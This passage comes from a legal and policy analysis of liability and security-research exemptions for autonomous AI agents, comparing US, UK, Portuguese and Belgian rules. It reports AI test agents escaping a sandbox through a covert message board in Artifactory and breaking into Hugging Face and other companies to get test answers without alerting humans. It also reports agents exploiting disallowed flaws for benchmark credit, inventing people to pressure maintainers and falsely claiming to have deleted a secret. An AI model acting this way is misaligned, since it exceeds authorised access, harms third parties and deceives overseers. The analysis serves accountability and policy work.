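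The column of the table that applies to an operator can also change during a run. An operator who learns that the agent is inside a stranger's server and leaves it running can't claim to be surprised by what it does afterwards. In *R v Miller* (1983), the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a squatter who accidentally set fire to a mattress with a cigarette, woke up, saw it smouldering and moved to another room. No court seems to have applied this reasoning to an autonomous agent, but it would fit the case of an operator who notices an attack and lets it continue.

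Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments and containment measures, since these can help defeat an accusation of recklessness. But the same record could be used to prove that a careful company knew what might happen. An operator who never thought about the risks leaves no such evidence, and recklessness usually can't be proved unless the operator was aware of a risk.

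### The disclosures that began in July 2026

These questions became urgent when four leading AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. In each case the company was testing its own model, directly or through a contractor, so it couldn't blame a separate developer.

OpenAI's disclosure came first. Its models were taking ExploitGym, a test that asks agents to turn software flaws into working attacks. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the answers, and broke in to get them. According to Cohen and colleagues, Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and described about 17,000 actions, but OpenAI did not identify its own models as the attackers until days later.

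A lawsuit against OpenAI suggests there was much more time to react to the Hugging Face breach than first appeared. In the account that Cohen and colleagues gave in early August, the models found a way onto the internet on 9 July and breached Hugging Face two days later. The complaint, described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), draws on reports OpenAI and METR published on 26 August. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet except for an internal copy of Artifactory, a tool for storing software packages. The agents allegedly turned it into a covert message board, used a flaw in it to reach the internet by 26 May, and took administrator control of it on 26 June. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July but resumed the tests on 7 July.

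On 10 and 11 July, according to the complaint, agents used leaked credentials to request access to private datasets at Hugging Face. They then uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's servers reveal confidential information. About 700 agents took part. Some recognised in their reasoning that their actions were unethical and outside their task, but none tried to tell a human.

The dates matter more to the company's liability than the number of agents does. A break-in two days after an unexpected escape could be an accident that nobody had time to prevent, but that is much harder to argue for a break-in more than six weeks after the first escape, if staff knew about the escape at the time. Whether this was bad luck, negligence or something worse would probably depend on what staff understood on 5 July and why they thought it was safe to restart two days later.

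OpenAI also had some warning from the test itself. According to the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the paper introducing ExploitGym appeared on 11 May and had co-authors from OpenAI. It reported that GPT-5.5 captured 210 targets but earned credit for only 120, because it reached the other 90 through flaws it was not supposed to use. This shows that researchers knew agents would depart from their assigned method. It is weaker evidence that anyone expected them to leave the test and attack a company.

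OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to run the search that found its first three break-ins by Claude models. Two of the three victims had not noticed. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked a company during testing. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, Meta said that Irregular, an outside security-testing company, had given the model internet access by mistake. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked other companies, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review investigation.

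In two further cases in May, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and the code-sharing platform RubyGems to share test answers. OpenAI disclosed neither incident until outside researchers found them. Newsroom America reports that the company probably had no legal duty to disclose them. State AI laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require reports only of events that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve certain kinds of dangerous deception.

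### What prosecutors might do

On 2 June, about seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Attorney General to prioritise computer crime cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, by Eric Tucker (2026) of the Associated Press, reported that former Department of Justice officials doubted that the order fitted these incidents. Kiran Raj thought it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the attacks. Even if an agent meant to break in, he said, its intent would be hard to attribute to the company.

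Michael Zweiback, who once led a federal cybercrime unit in Los Angeles, was less reassuring. He said the department has laws for companies that test agents recklessly, and that prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of one. Prosecutors do have that discretion, but they would face the same difficulty over intentional access. Sid Mody, another former cybercrime prosecutor, thought the law could develop in several directions.

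Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That would exclude almost any experimenter, including some whom the Act covers. Morris, for example, wanted to expose weak security, but the way he did it was a crime. However, Patel was describing how the FBI should use its resources, and his remark does not bind prosecutors. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. The FBI had not announced an investigation by 24 September, when Tucker reported these statements.

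A lone artist or researcher can't be sure that prosecutors will be as patient with them as they have been with large companies. Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* compares the companies' treatment with that of Aaron Swartz, who downloaded academic articles in bulk. Swartz faced 13 felony counts with a maximum sentence of 35 years, and died before his trial. Even an operator with a good defence would still face the legal costs of getting to trial.

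### Civil claims against an operator

Lawsuits are a more realistic threat because many don't require intent. An outsider suing for negligence must show that the operator owed them a duty of care, took less care than was reasonable, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, sees plausible grounds for such a claim against OpenAI, according to Newsroom America. The plaintiff would argue that the company should have used a stronger sandbox and watched the agents more closely.

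Operators will usually argue that they could not have foreseen what the agent did, but this argument gets weaker with every incident that reaches the news. Calo told AFP that the first company to be sued could point to the lack of precedent, but later ones could not. An operator who now gives a hacking agent an open internet connection would struggle to call a break-in unforeseeable. The same is true of a libellous blog post after the MJ Rathbun incident.

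Outsiders may also have trouble explaining what went wrong inside the agent. Anat Lior told Axios that this need not defeat a claim. If a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer that somebody was at fault without examining the car's software. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) similarly proposes that when an AI model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim should be able to take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness.

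The kind of harm may be a bigger obstacle. In negligence cases, courts most readily compensate physical injury and property damage. They are much more reluctant to compensate lost money, lost time or distress alone, which are the usual results of a public experiment. A software maintainer who spends a weekend arguing with an agent's invented supporters has a real grievance, but probably no claim in negligence. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would, which would greatly help the people whom agents pester.

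The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets victims sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year. But they must show a violation of the Act, which again raises the problem of intent. The Act doesn't allow claims for negligent software design. On 5 August, a US appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a claim under the Act against Perplexity, whose AI agents had covertly accessed customers' private Amazon accounts. Independent Tribune points out that those agents were working for the customers, so the decision offers little guidance on an agent that breaks in on its own.

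#### Defamation by an agent

Defamation is one of the most likely claims against an operator whose agent can publish. A Stanford HAI article predicted that artificial agents would be accused of libel, bribery and other offences involving language. A defamation claimant must show that the agent published something damaging about them to other people. Insults and opinions don't normally count, but invented details presented as fact can. Scott Shambaugh could therefore do little about a post that merely called him insecure.

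In the United States, liability for defamation also depends on the operator's state of mind. A private individual generally has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. An operator who never read the post can hardly have known that it was false, so the operator could face less legal risk when an agent defames a public figure than when it defames a private individual. If Shambaugh counted as a private individual, he could argue that it was careless to let an agent instructed to stand its ground publish unchecked posts about real people.

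English law is tougher on publishers. The claimant must show serious harm to their reputation, but doesn't have to prove that the author was careless. People who only help to distribute a statement have a defence if they took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect it was defamatory. It is an open question whether the operator is the author of words that an agent chose, or something more like a distributor. An operator who set up the blog and told the agent to write on it would have difficulty arguing that they only helped to distribute its posts.

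Liability doesn't help an outsider who can't identify the operator. MJ Rathbun's operator came forward without giving his name, and an anonymous person with a rented server can be harder to sue than a large company.

#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the operator would have to compensate outsiders for harm the agent caused even if the operator had taken every reasonable precaution. The common law applies this rule to the keeper of a wild animal, who must pay for the harm it does even if its cage was locked. A dog's keeper traditionally pays without fault only if they knew the dog was dangerous. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the AI companies to someone who keeps a tiger and doesn't lock the cage, which describes negligence rather than strict liability.

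The essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues for going further. It proposes treating an agent's actions as those of the company that deployed it and, when liability depends on intent, asking whether the AI had that intent. On this view, companies will spend money on preventing harm if they must pay in any case, but on paperwork if they can escape liability by showing that they were careful. The advice to document every decision about safeguards gives this some support.

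Treating an agent like an employee would also prevent a company from reducing its liability by using software instead of a person. Weil wrote that OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face as part of the job. It seems strange that the company's position should improve because it used software it understood less well than it would have understood the employee.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence instead, partly because it gives more weight to the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. A judge deciding whether an experimenter took reasonable care can consider the experiment's purpose, which would be irrelevant under strict liability. Calo expects American courts to resist strict liability if they regard AI as socially useful.

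A company that had to pay for every incident it found would also have less reason to look. Two of Anthropic's first three victims learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic went looking. Ramakrishnan thinks the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks in general, which is why he also wants regulation before harm happens. This is a reason not to rely on any kind of liability alone, but strict liability probably makes the problem worse, since even a careful company would pay for what it disclosed.

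Strict liability has much in its favour for public experiments. The experimenter chooses to expose strangers to a risk they never agreed to and may gain nothing from. Requiring the experimenter to pay for the damage still allows the experiment to go ahead. But under this rule, people with little money could run risks they could never pay for, and people who planned to pay might give up useful work.

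### The lawsuit against OpenAI and the liability shield

Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, chose not to sue. According to Newsroom America, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, cited a lack of resources and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. He still called the attack a crime and wanted lawmakers to respond. If a company of that size considers a lawsuit too expensive, a volunteer programmer is unlikely to bring one.

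On 29 September, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court. LASST wants an injunction, not damages. It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing others to do so. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

LASST must first show that it suffered a loss of its own, because it is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST relies on dozens of hours that its staff diverted from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. This argument is promising because the state's Supreme Court accepted in California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023) that an organisation can sue if it spent staff time responding to an unfair practice that threatened its mission, as long as it didn't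 spend the time on the lawsuit itself.

The suit also tests a Californian law, in force since January 2026, under which defendants who developed or used an AI system cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. LASST must still prove its case, and OpenAI can still deny that it acted knowingly. LASST therefore alleges that employees or officers caused the access "with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Avery Lotz, Axios, 2026). LASST's best evidence is probably the gap between the escape in May and the attack in July.

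Even if LASST wins, little might change. LASST wants an injunction that would, in part, forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without permission, directly or through its agents, and OpenAI could answer that it has never done so knowingly. But LASST also asks the court to ban unfair practices that threaten serious public harm, and such an order could cover how OpenAI runs its tests. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

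By late September, California, Alabama, Montana and a coalition of 15 other states had demanded information from OpenAI under consumer protection laws, which legislators wrote mainly to catch companies that cheat their customers. Senator Josh Hawley had also opened an investigation.

Eleanor Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the federal government would not give AI companies a "liability shield", and that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack. He told lawmakers that the companies were asking for an exemption. Congress may well go further towards holding AI companies liable. Democrats, who won control of both chambers in November, were preparing bills for January that may clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards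 and Liability* (2026). A House Democrat had already circulated a draft that would make it easier for victims to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Bessent was talking about large companies, but his objection also matters for artists and independent researchers. OpenAI was testing how dangerous its models were, the sort of purpose an exemption for red-teamers would normally protect. Such an exemption would have to either exclude the companies with the most dangerous agents or cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

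### Who would gain from an exemption

Hacking offences depend on intent and knowledge, so experimenters whose agents misbehave unexpectedly arguably already avoid criminal liability. If so, an exemption would matter mainly for people who deliberately test other people's systems and for anyone facing a civil claim.

This is mostly right about convictions, but less convincing as a reason for experimenters to feel safe. The law on foreseen break-ins is untested, and people who study how agents fail are the most likely to foresee one. A researcher who releases an agent to see whether it will hack a stranger can't easily claim afterwards that they hadn't thought of the possibility. They probably lack the required intent, but might have to persuade a prosecutor or a jury of that. Clearer law on when foresight amounts to intent would help them, and it need not excuse anyone who meant to break in.

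An exemption for deliberate tests would remove liability where outsiders have the strongest complaint. A tester's purpose alone can't be enough to qualify. Morris wanted to show that network security was inadequate, and he succeeded, but he disguised the worm's origin, made it hard to kill, and sent it to machines whose owners had never heard of him. An exemption for everyone with an educational purpose might have covered him, but one that required testers to avoid harm would not have.

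An exemption from civil claims would help ordinary experimenters most, since a careless operator can lose a negligence case without intending any harm. It would also hurt outsiders most, because they usually have to sue for compensation and would otherwise bear the loss themselves. A prosecution punishes the operator, but any fine goes to the state. Even if the worst-affected site had received the $10,050 that Morris had to pay, the money would have covered less than a fifth of its costs.

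## Exemptions for security research in criminal and copyright law

Several countries already excuse people who break into computers to look for flaws. Their legislators and prosecutors had to protect careful testers without also protecting someone like Morris, so they all required more than a good purpose. The table applies the five questions to four exemptions now in force and one that the British government has proposed.

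| Exemption | Who qualifies | What it covers | Main conditions | Liability lifted | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US charging policy (2022) | Anyone | Access to a computer to test or fix a security flaw | Work designed to avoid harm; findings used mainly for security | Federal prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Federal prosecutors |
| UK proposal (as of May 2026) | Accredited British nationals | Scanning systems that face the internet | Test in person; stop once a flaw is found | Conviction for unauthorised access | A criminal court |
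| Portugal (2025) | Anyone | Unauthorised access and interception to find flaws | No disruption; no extra profit; immediate report | Punishment for those two offences | Prosecutors and courts |
| Belgium (2023, revised 2024) | Anyone | Looking for flaws in other people's systems | No intent to harm; only necessary steps; report within 24 hours | Punishment for hacking and some related offences | Prosecutors and courts |
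| US copyright exemption (since 2015) | Anyone | Breaking a digital lock on software to find security flaws | Own device or owner's permission; setting designed to avoid harm | Liability under the ban on breaking digital locks | Courts, under a rule reviewed every three years |

### The American charging policy

The American policy has the fewest formal requirements. The Department of Justice treats access to a computer as good-faith research if the person does it solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, works in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and uses the findings mainly to make that type of device or service safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify, even if they call it research. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before charging anyone under the Act, so a local office can't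 easily ignore the policy.

A tester needs no degree, employer or permission from the system's owner, which suits freelance red-teamers, but the word "solely" could exclude many artists. Suppose an artist breaks into a museum's ticketing system, projects the visitor list onto the museum's wall, and reports the flaw to the museum the next morning. The artist may have wanted the museum to fix the flaw, but that was hardly the only purpose, and displaying the names did nothing to avoid harm.

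The policy also covers only security flaws, which leaves out much AI research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that people test AI systems for discrimination, inaccuracy and toxic output too, and that protections written for security work may not cover those tests.

State prosecutors don't have to follow the policy, and states have their own computer crime laws. In 2021, the governor of Missouri called for the prosecution of a newspaper reporter who had found that a state website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers to anyone who viewed a page's source code. The reporter had warned the state and held his story until it took the pages down, which is roughly what most definitions of good faith require. A county prosecutor declined to bring charges about four months later.

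The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing under the same Act, and a later administration could withdraw it. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges, so new ones could in principle charge someone for a test that their predecessors would have let pass. Citing the old policy probably wouldn't help the researcher much, because it creates no enforceable rights, as disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) points out.

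### The British proposal

British law has no such exemption. A tester who knowingly enters a system without permission commits an offence, even if the owner later welcomes the test. The CyberUp Campaign, which speaks for much of the security industry, has pressed for a statutory defence since 2020. The timeline in Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* shows how slowly governments responded. The Home Secretary announced a review in 2021. In January 2025 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected amendments that he thought could give criminals a loophole. That December the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence.

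In March 2026, Lord Katz told the House of Lords that the government was working on a "limited defence" for "trusted cyber security researchers", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The defence would apply only to section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, the offence of unauthorised access. A tester who accidentally crashed a system could still be charged under section 3 with recklessly impairing it.

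In May, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported details of the plans from people briefed on them. The defence would cover only scanning, which means sending requests to internet systems to learn what software they run and whether it has known weaknesses. Commercial services such as Shodan and Censys already do this continuously from outside Britain. Researchers would have to stop once they identified a flaw, without checking whether it was real or how serious it was. They would also have to carry out the test themselves and could not direct anyone else to do it.

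The researcher would also have to be a British national with an accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, the only body that can award chartered status in the profession. Officials reportedly said that about 300 people hold this accreditation, roughly 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 people who work in the industry.

The government's main worry is that criminals would use a broader defence as cover. Jarvis told Parliament in February that any change must not weaken action against cyber criminals and needed "strong safeguards to prevent misuse" (Parallel Parliament, *Cybersecurity*, 2026). In the March debate, Lord Fuller said that a defence risked becoming a hacker's charter. The concern has some merit, because trying a leaked password can be the first step of a theft or of a helpful report, and a thief caught at that point would naturally claim to be writing a report.

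Lord Clement-Jones, who had proposed the amendment under debate, replied that the demand came from the security industry and not from hackers wanting to cover their tracks. That is true but doesn't fully answer the objection, since other people could still claim a defence written for the industry. A better reply is that courts can check some kinds of evidence fairly easily, such as whether a person told the owner about a flaw before anyone asked or first mentioned research after an arrest.

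Critics told The Record that the rule about stopping would make most reports nearly worthless, because owners usually want proof that a flaw is real before they act. They called the accreditation requirement "pay to play" and said it would shut out academics, hobbyists and people at small firms, who find many of the reported flaws. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, said it would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Some sources suspected that ministers mainly wanted to reduce the legal exposure of a state agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, which said that its activities comply with the law.

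The accreditation rule is particularly hard to defend as a way of preventing harm, because it would restrict who in Britain may do something that foreign companies already do routinely to British systems. The rule about stopping has a better rationale, because confirming a flaw often requires entering the system and sometimes reading other people's data. But a law could permit the least intrusive proof that would convince the system's owner, which is close to what Belgium does.

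The CyberUp campaign has proposed a four-part alternative, according to Computer Weekly's *CyberUK 2026* (2026). For several years it has argued that courts should consider whether an act's benefits outweighed its harms, whether the act was proportionate, what the person intended and whether they were competent to do it. This would protect far more people than the government's plan, but they would be less sure beforehand whether they were protected.

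The government plans to include the reform in a National Security Bill, which the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) presents mainly as a response to the 2024 Southport attack. The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* reported in May that the government had not published a draft and was expected to introduce the bill later in the year. The bill was still "forthcoming" in the summer, when CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* described a Lords debate on a separate cyber security bill. Parliament has already passed a different measure, the National Security (State Threats) Act 2026, which deals with bodies involved in threats from foreign powers, according to its long title in UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026).

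The details of the proposals may change. The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining them with the industry. Lord Katz had said in March that the defence needed to be workable for a range of researchers, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of 300 people.

### Portugal and Belgium

Portugal has a broader exemption. Decree-Law 125/2025, adopted in December 2025 to bring EU cybersecurity rules into national law, added an article to the country's cybercrime law for acts in the public interest. The article removes the punishment for unauthorised access and interception if the person was only looking for flaws and meant to improve security by disclosing them.

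Most of the conditions concern the tester's conduct. The flaw must not be one that the tester or their employer created. Testers may not seek any gain beyond their normal professional pay, and they must immediately report what they find to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity authority. They may not interrupt the service or alter its data, and the law specifically excludes methods such as phishing, stealing passwords, flooding a server with traffic and installing malicious software. They must keep any data they obtain confidential and delete it within ten days after the owner fixes the flaw.

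Belgium has let people look for security flaws in computer systems without the owner's permission since February 2023. Under its 2024 cybersecurity law, testers must have no intent to defraud or cause harm and may do only what is necessary and proportionate to show that a flaw exists. They must send a short notice to the owner and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium within 24 hours of discovering the flaw, and a full report within 72 hours. They may not publish anything about it without the centre's consent.

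Both countries let a tester go far enough to prove that a flaw is real, and neither requires accreditation. They rely on prompt reporting to separate researchers from criminals, which seems sensible because criminals rarely report themselves to a government agency. But the Belgian rule on publication would be a serious obstacle for artists and journalists, who usually want to show the public something, because the centre could delay or refuse publication.

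British companies say they are at a disadvantage against competitors in Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. According to The Record, industry representatives also say that none of those countries has reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals because of its rules. If true, this considerably weakens the British government's case. But the claim comes from people who want the law changed, and a lack of reported difficulty is weaker evidence than a study of failed prosecutions would be.

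### Copyright and AI testing

In the United States, a tester can also face liability under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from breaking the digital locks that protect copyrighted works, which include most software. Good-faith security research has had an exemption since 2015. The tester must work on a lawfully acquired device or have the system owner's permission, and must work in an environment designed to avoid harm. The exemption originally required a "controlled" environment, but the Copyright Office dropped that word in 2018 after researchers complained that it might stop them from testing systems where people use them.

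AI researchers asked for their own exemption in the review that ended in 2024. It would have protected people who test models for trustworthiness, including for faults unrelated to security, such as bias. The Department of Justice and members of Congress wrote to the Copyright Office calling for specific protections. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, acknowledged that such testing was valuable but refused the exemption.

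The Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies that controlled the platforms and could suspend accounts, which an exemption from section 1201 would not have changed. It also concluded that three common techniques don't break a digital lock. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, these are writing prompts that get past a model's guardrails, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests.

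The center's article presents this reasoning as good news. It was written by representatives of a group that had asked for the clarification, so they had an interest in finding some success in the refusal. The article is still largely right about those three techniques, although a court could disagree. Researchers who break encryption to study a model's bias are in a weaker position, because the existing exemption covers only security research.

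The analysis is also limited to digital locks. An operator whose agent opens a new account after every ban may not be breaking one, but is still breaching the site's terms and could face a computer crime charge if the agent continues after a written demand to stop.

A new review began in 2026. Petitions were due by 24 August and comments on renewing existing exemptions by 28 September, according to disclose.io, a project that campaigns for legal protection of security researchers. It urged people who use advanced AI models in their security work to tell the Copyright Office, which bases its decision on the written record. Anyone who seeks an AI exemption again will need stronger evidence than in 2024, with examples of digital locks that prevented useful research.

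### Running an agent under these rules

All of these exemptions assume that the tester chooses what to do next, but an autonomous agent makes most of those choices for its operator. The Record found that the British plans in particular did not address whether testing by an AI system could satisfy a rule that accredited people test in person. In February, an MP had asked whether ministers were discussing changes to let security professionals use AI tools more freely. Jarvis answered only that a review was under way, according to Parallel Parliament.

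The "in person" rule must allow researchers to use software, since nobody scans the internet by hand. A workable interpretation would be that the researcher must choose the steps. The user of a conventional scanner selects the requests and enters the addresses, so the user is still doing the test. An agent told to "find weaknesses in this company" picks the addresses and methods itself, much like a junior colleague, and the proposal would not let a researcher direct a junior colleague either. The operator could comply by approving each step, but then the agent would no longer be autonomous.

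Stopping at discovery is hard for a different reason. A human tester can recognise a flaw and write it up, but an agent whose goal is to get into a system will treat the flaw as a way in. Instructions to stop would help somewhat, but according to the analyses of the AISI incident, attacks almost never ended once they had begun. A more reliable method is to give the agent tools that can detect a weakness but not exploit it, and to have separate software cut its connection when it records a finding. Even this can fail if the agent can write and run its own code.

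Belgium's 24-hour deadline for giving notice runs from discovery, but there is also some doubt about when discovery happens. If an agent finds a flaw on Friday evening and its operator reads the log on Monday morning, the operator may already have missed the deadline. The operator could argue that only a person can legally discover something, but that reading would give operators a reason not to check their logs. Having the agent send the notice itself would solve the timing problem, but agents sometimes report work they have not done, as Ash did when it claimed to have deleted a secret.

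Portugal's list of forbidden methods creates a similar problem. An agent that gets stuck may turn to those methods, as Mythos 5 did when it invented people to pressure a project's maintainers. An operator who can't predict whether the agent will do this can't honestly promise beforehand that the test will stay within the exemption. The operator might still escape conviction for lack of intent, but the exemption would not be the reason.

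The American condition is the easiest to satisfy, because it depends on how the tester designed the work. An operator can design a test to avoid harm without foreseeing the agent's every step, as long as the design makes harmful steps impossible or very difficult. For a security scan, that would mean a fixed list of addresses the agent can contact, a limit on its traffic, no ability to post or send email, and a person watching who can stop it. AISI adopted much the same principle for its own tests after July. An instruction to the agent, such as the one telling MJ Rathbun not to be offensive, would hardly count as a design.

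An agent can't meet all three conditions. It can't test "in person" in any useful sense, and it can stop at discovery only if something outside it enforces the stop. It can run within a design that avoids harm if its operator tightly restricts what it can do, but the experiments that most need protection are the ones whose operators don't want those restrictions.

### Testing a flawed system and releasing a risky one

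These conditions are strict even for an agent that looks for flaws in somebody else's system, and most public experiments have a different purpose. AISI was testing how well seven models could hack, not whether GitHub or a volunteer's software project was secure. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face to find test answers. Neither organisation could plausibly say that its agents accessed those computers solely to test them for flaws and make them safer.

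Security researchers test for dangers that already exist, whereas an experimenter who releases a risky agent introduces the danger. The owner of a tested system bears some risk from the test but also gets a report, and may avoid a worse attack later. The people exposed to a risky agent don't own what is being studied and mostly get nothing back, although Hugging Face presumably learned something about its own weak points. Portugal's requirement that testers did not create the flaw comes close to separating the two cases, though its drafters were probably thinking of people who plant a weakness and then claim credit for finding it.

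Treating the internet itself as the flawed system would let anyone test everybody, and no one in particular would receive a report they could act on. The argument for doing so is that agents will soon be everywhere, forums and inboxes can't cope with them, and a harmless trial run shows this before criminals do. This argument has some force and explains why people find such experiments interesting, but Morris could have said much the same about networks in 1988. An experimenter who wants to know whether a forum can detect agents could ask the forum's owner for permission to test it, and the owner might well agree.

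The case is harder when an operator uses an agent for ordinary security work. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 told Computer Weekly that defenders need automated scanning and "agentic red-teaming" to keep up with attackers, who don't worry about the Computer Misuse Act. This is a good reason not to exclude agents from an exemption altogether. An operator who has a company's consent doesn't need an exemption to run an agent against that company's systems. But if the agent reaches systems that belong to others, the company can't consent on their behalf.

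Connecticut's 2026 law on advanced AI defines a cyberattack as damaging access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", according to disclose.io. An authorised test is therefore not an attack unless the agent goes beyond the systems it is authorised to access. Connecticut's law and similar ones in California, New York and Illinois all concern attacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight", but only Connecticut's includes authorisation in the definition. An agent doing an authorised scan could easily count as unsupervised, and in the other three states only the very high threshold for deaths or damage excludes ordinary tests. All four laws impose duties on large developers and none protects or punishes testers, but Connecticut's wording would also work well in an exemption.

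### Whether fear of the law deters research

The case for exemptions depends partly on how much useful work people avoid for fear of prosecution. In November 2020, CyberUp found that 80% of security professionals worried about being prosecuted for doing their jobs, according to Computer Weekly. CyberUp Campaign's *CSR Bill a "golden opportunity" to reform CMA* (2026) reports that Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group, told MPs in February 2026 that the Computer Misuse Act can expose defenders to legal risk for routine investigative steps.

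Neither figure measures how much research was lost. CyberUp was campaigning to change the law when it ran its survey, and people with strong feelings about a law are more likely to answer questions about it. Even if the 80% is accurate, concern is easy to express, and nearly everyone who reported it was presumably still working in security. The campaign's estimate that reform could increase the industry's size by up to 20% is even harder to accept. That would add up to nearly £2.4 billion to annual revenues of £11.9 billion from amending one Act.

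A 2016 survey that the American agency NTIA helped organise came closer to measuring behaviour. Of the researchers who answered, 60% named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw, yet 92% said they generally coordinated their disclosures in some way. The question about legal threats also concerned telling the company, not doing the research. If this pattern is typical, fear of legal action may lead some people to test anyway and keep quiet about the result, which is worse for outsiders than either a reported flaw or no test.

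Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, told Computer Weekly that police came to his door after they wrongly connected his research with WannaCry, destructive malware that spread worldwide in 2017. He said that reform would let him look at things in more detail without worrying. A statutory defence would probably not have prevented the visit, because police investigate before they know whether someone has a defence, but it might have ended the matter sooner.

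Another researcher told The Record about admitting to a senior police officer that they had entered a criminal's network. The officer told them not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. The law had not deterred this researcher, but they complained, as others in the industry do, that a company can't buy insurance or instruct its staff based on such a remark. Industry bodies also say that some British firms move sensitive research to countries with clearer laws. In those cases the research is still done, but outside Britain.

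There is reasonable evidence that legal fear changes how researchers work, but only weak evidence that it prevents much research. One could test this better by comparing the change in the number and quality of reports to Belgian companies after February 2023 with the change in a neighbouring country that kept its old rules, allowing for the general rise in reported flaws.

Almost all of this evidence also concerns people who look for flaws in existing systems, so we can learn very little from it about people who release agents. The operator of MJ Rathbun and the operator of the ten-dollar agent both went ahead without an exemption, but we can't tell from two public cases how many others decided not to. It may also be right to deter people from sending unsupervised agents to argue with strangers.

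For testers who use AI, the models' safety filters may be the more immediate obstacle. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, its staff first tried to analyse the evidence with commercial models, but the filters blocked their requests, so they had to use an open-weight model on their own machines. An exemption from criminal law would not have helped, because Hugging Face was the victim and was examining its own systems. Only the companies that ran the filters could have allowed the requests. disclose.io expects the new state laws to make developers even more cautious about requests that resemble hacking, though it acknowledges that this is an inference and that no law requires such caution.

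## Company promises not to sue or ban testers

A change in criminal law would not solve several problems, including Hugging Face's trouble with safety filters. A developer decides what customers may do with its models and can close the accounts of those who break its rules. It can also let testers do more than other customers and promise not to punish them for it.

### How a company authorises a test

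*Safe Harbor*, a standard clause that disclose.io offers to companies, shows how these promises usually work. A company that adopts it declares that research under its policy is authorised under anti-hacking law. The company promises not to start or support legal action over accidental violations made in good faith, and not to sue testers for getting around technical controls. It also exempts the research from any terms of service that would interfere with it.

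Authorising a test beforehand can matter more than promising not to sue or ban the tester, because a prosecutor in a hacking case would have to prove that the tester lacked authorisation.

Companies also benefit from authorising research. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ*, clear authorisation may help distinguish a researcher's access from a data breach that some privacy laws would require the company to report. The drawback for customers is that they may not be told when a tester has seen their data.

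The word "accidental" would help an operator, because an agent that chooses its own steps can easily break a rule its operator meant to follow. It is less clear whether a violation counts as accidental if the operator ran the agent to see whether it would break rules.

### The 2024 proposal

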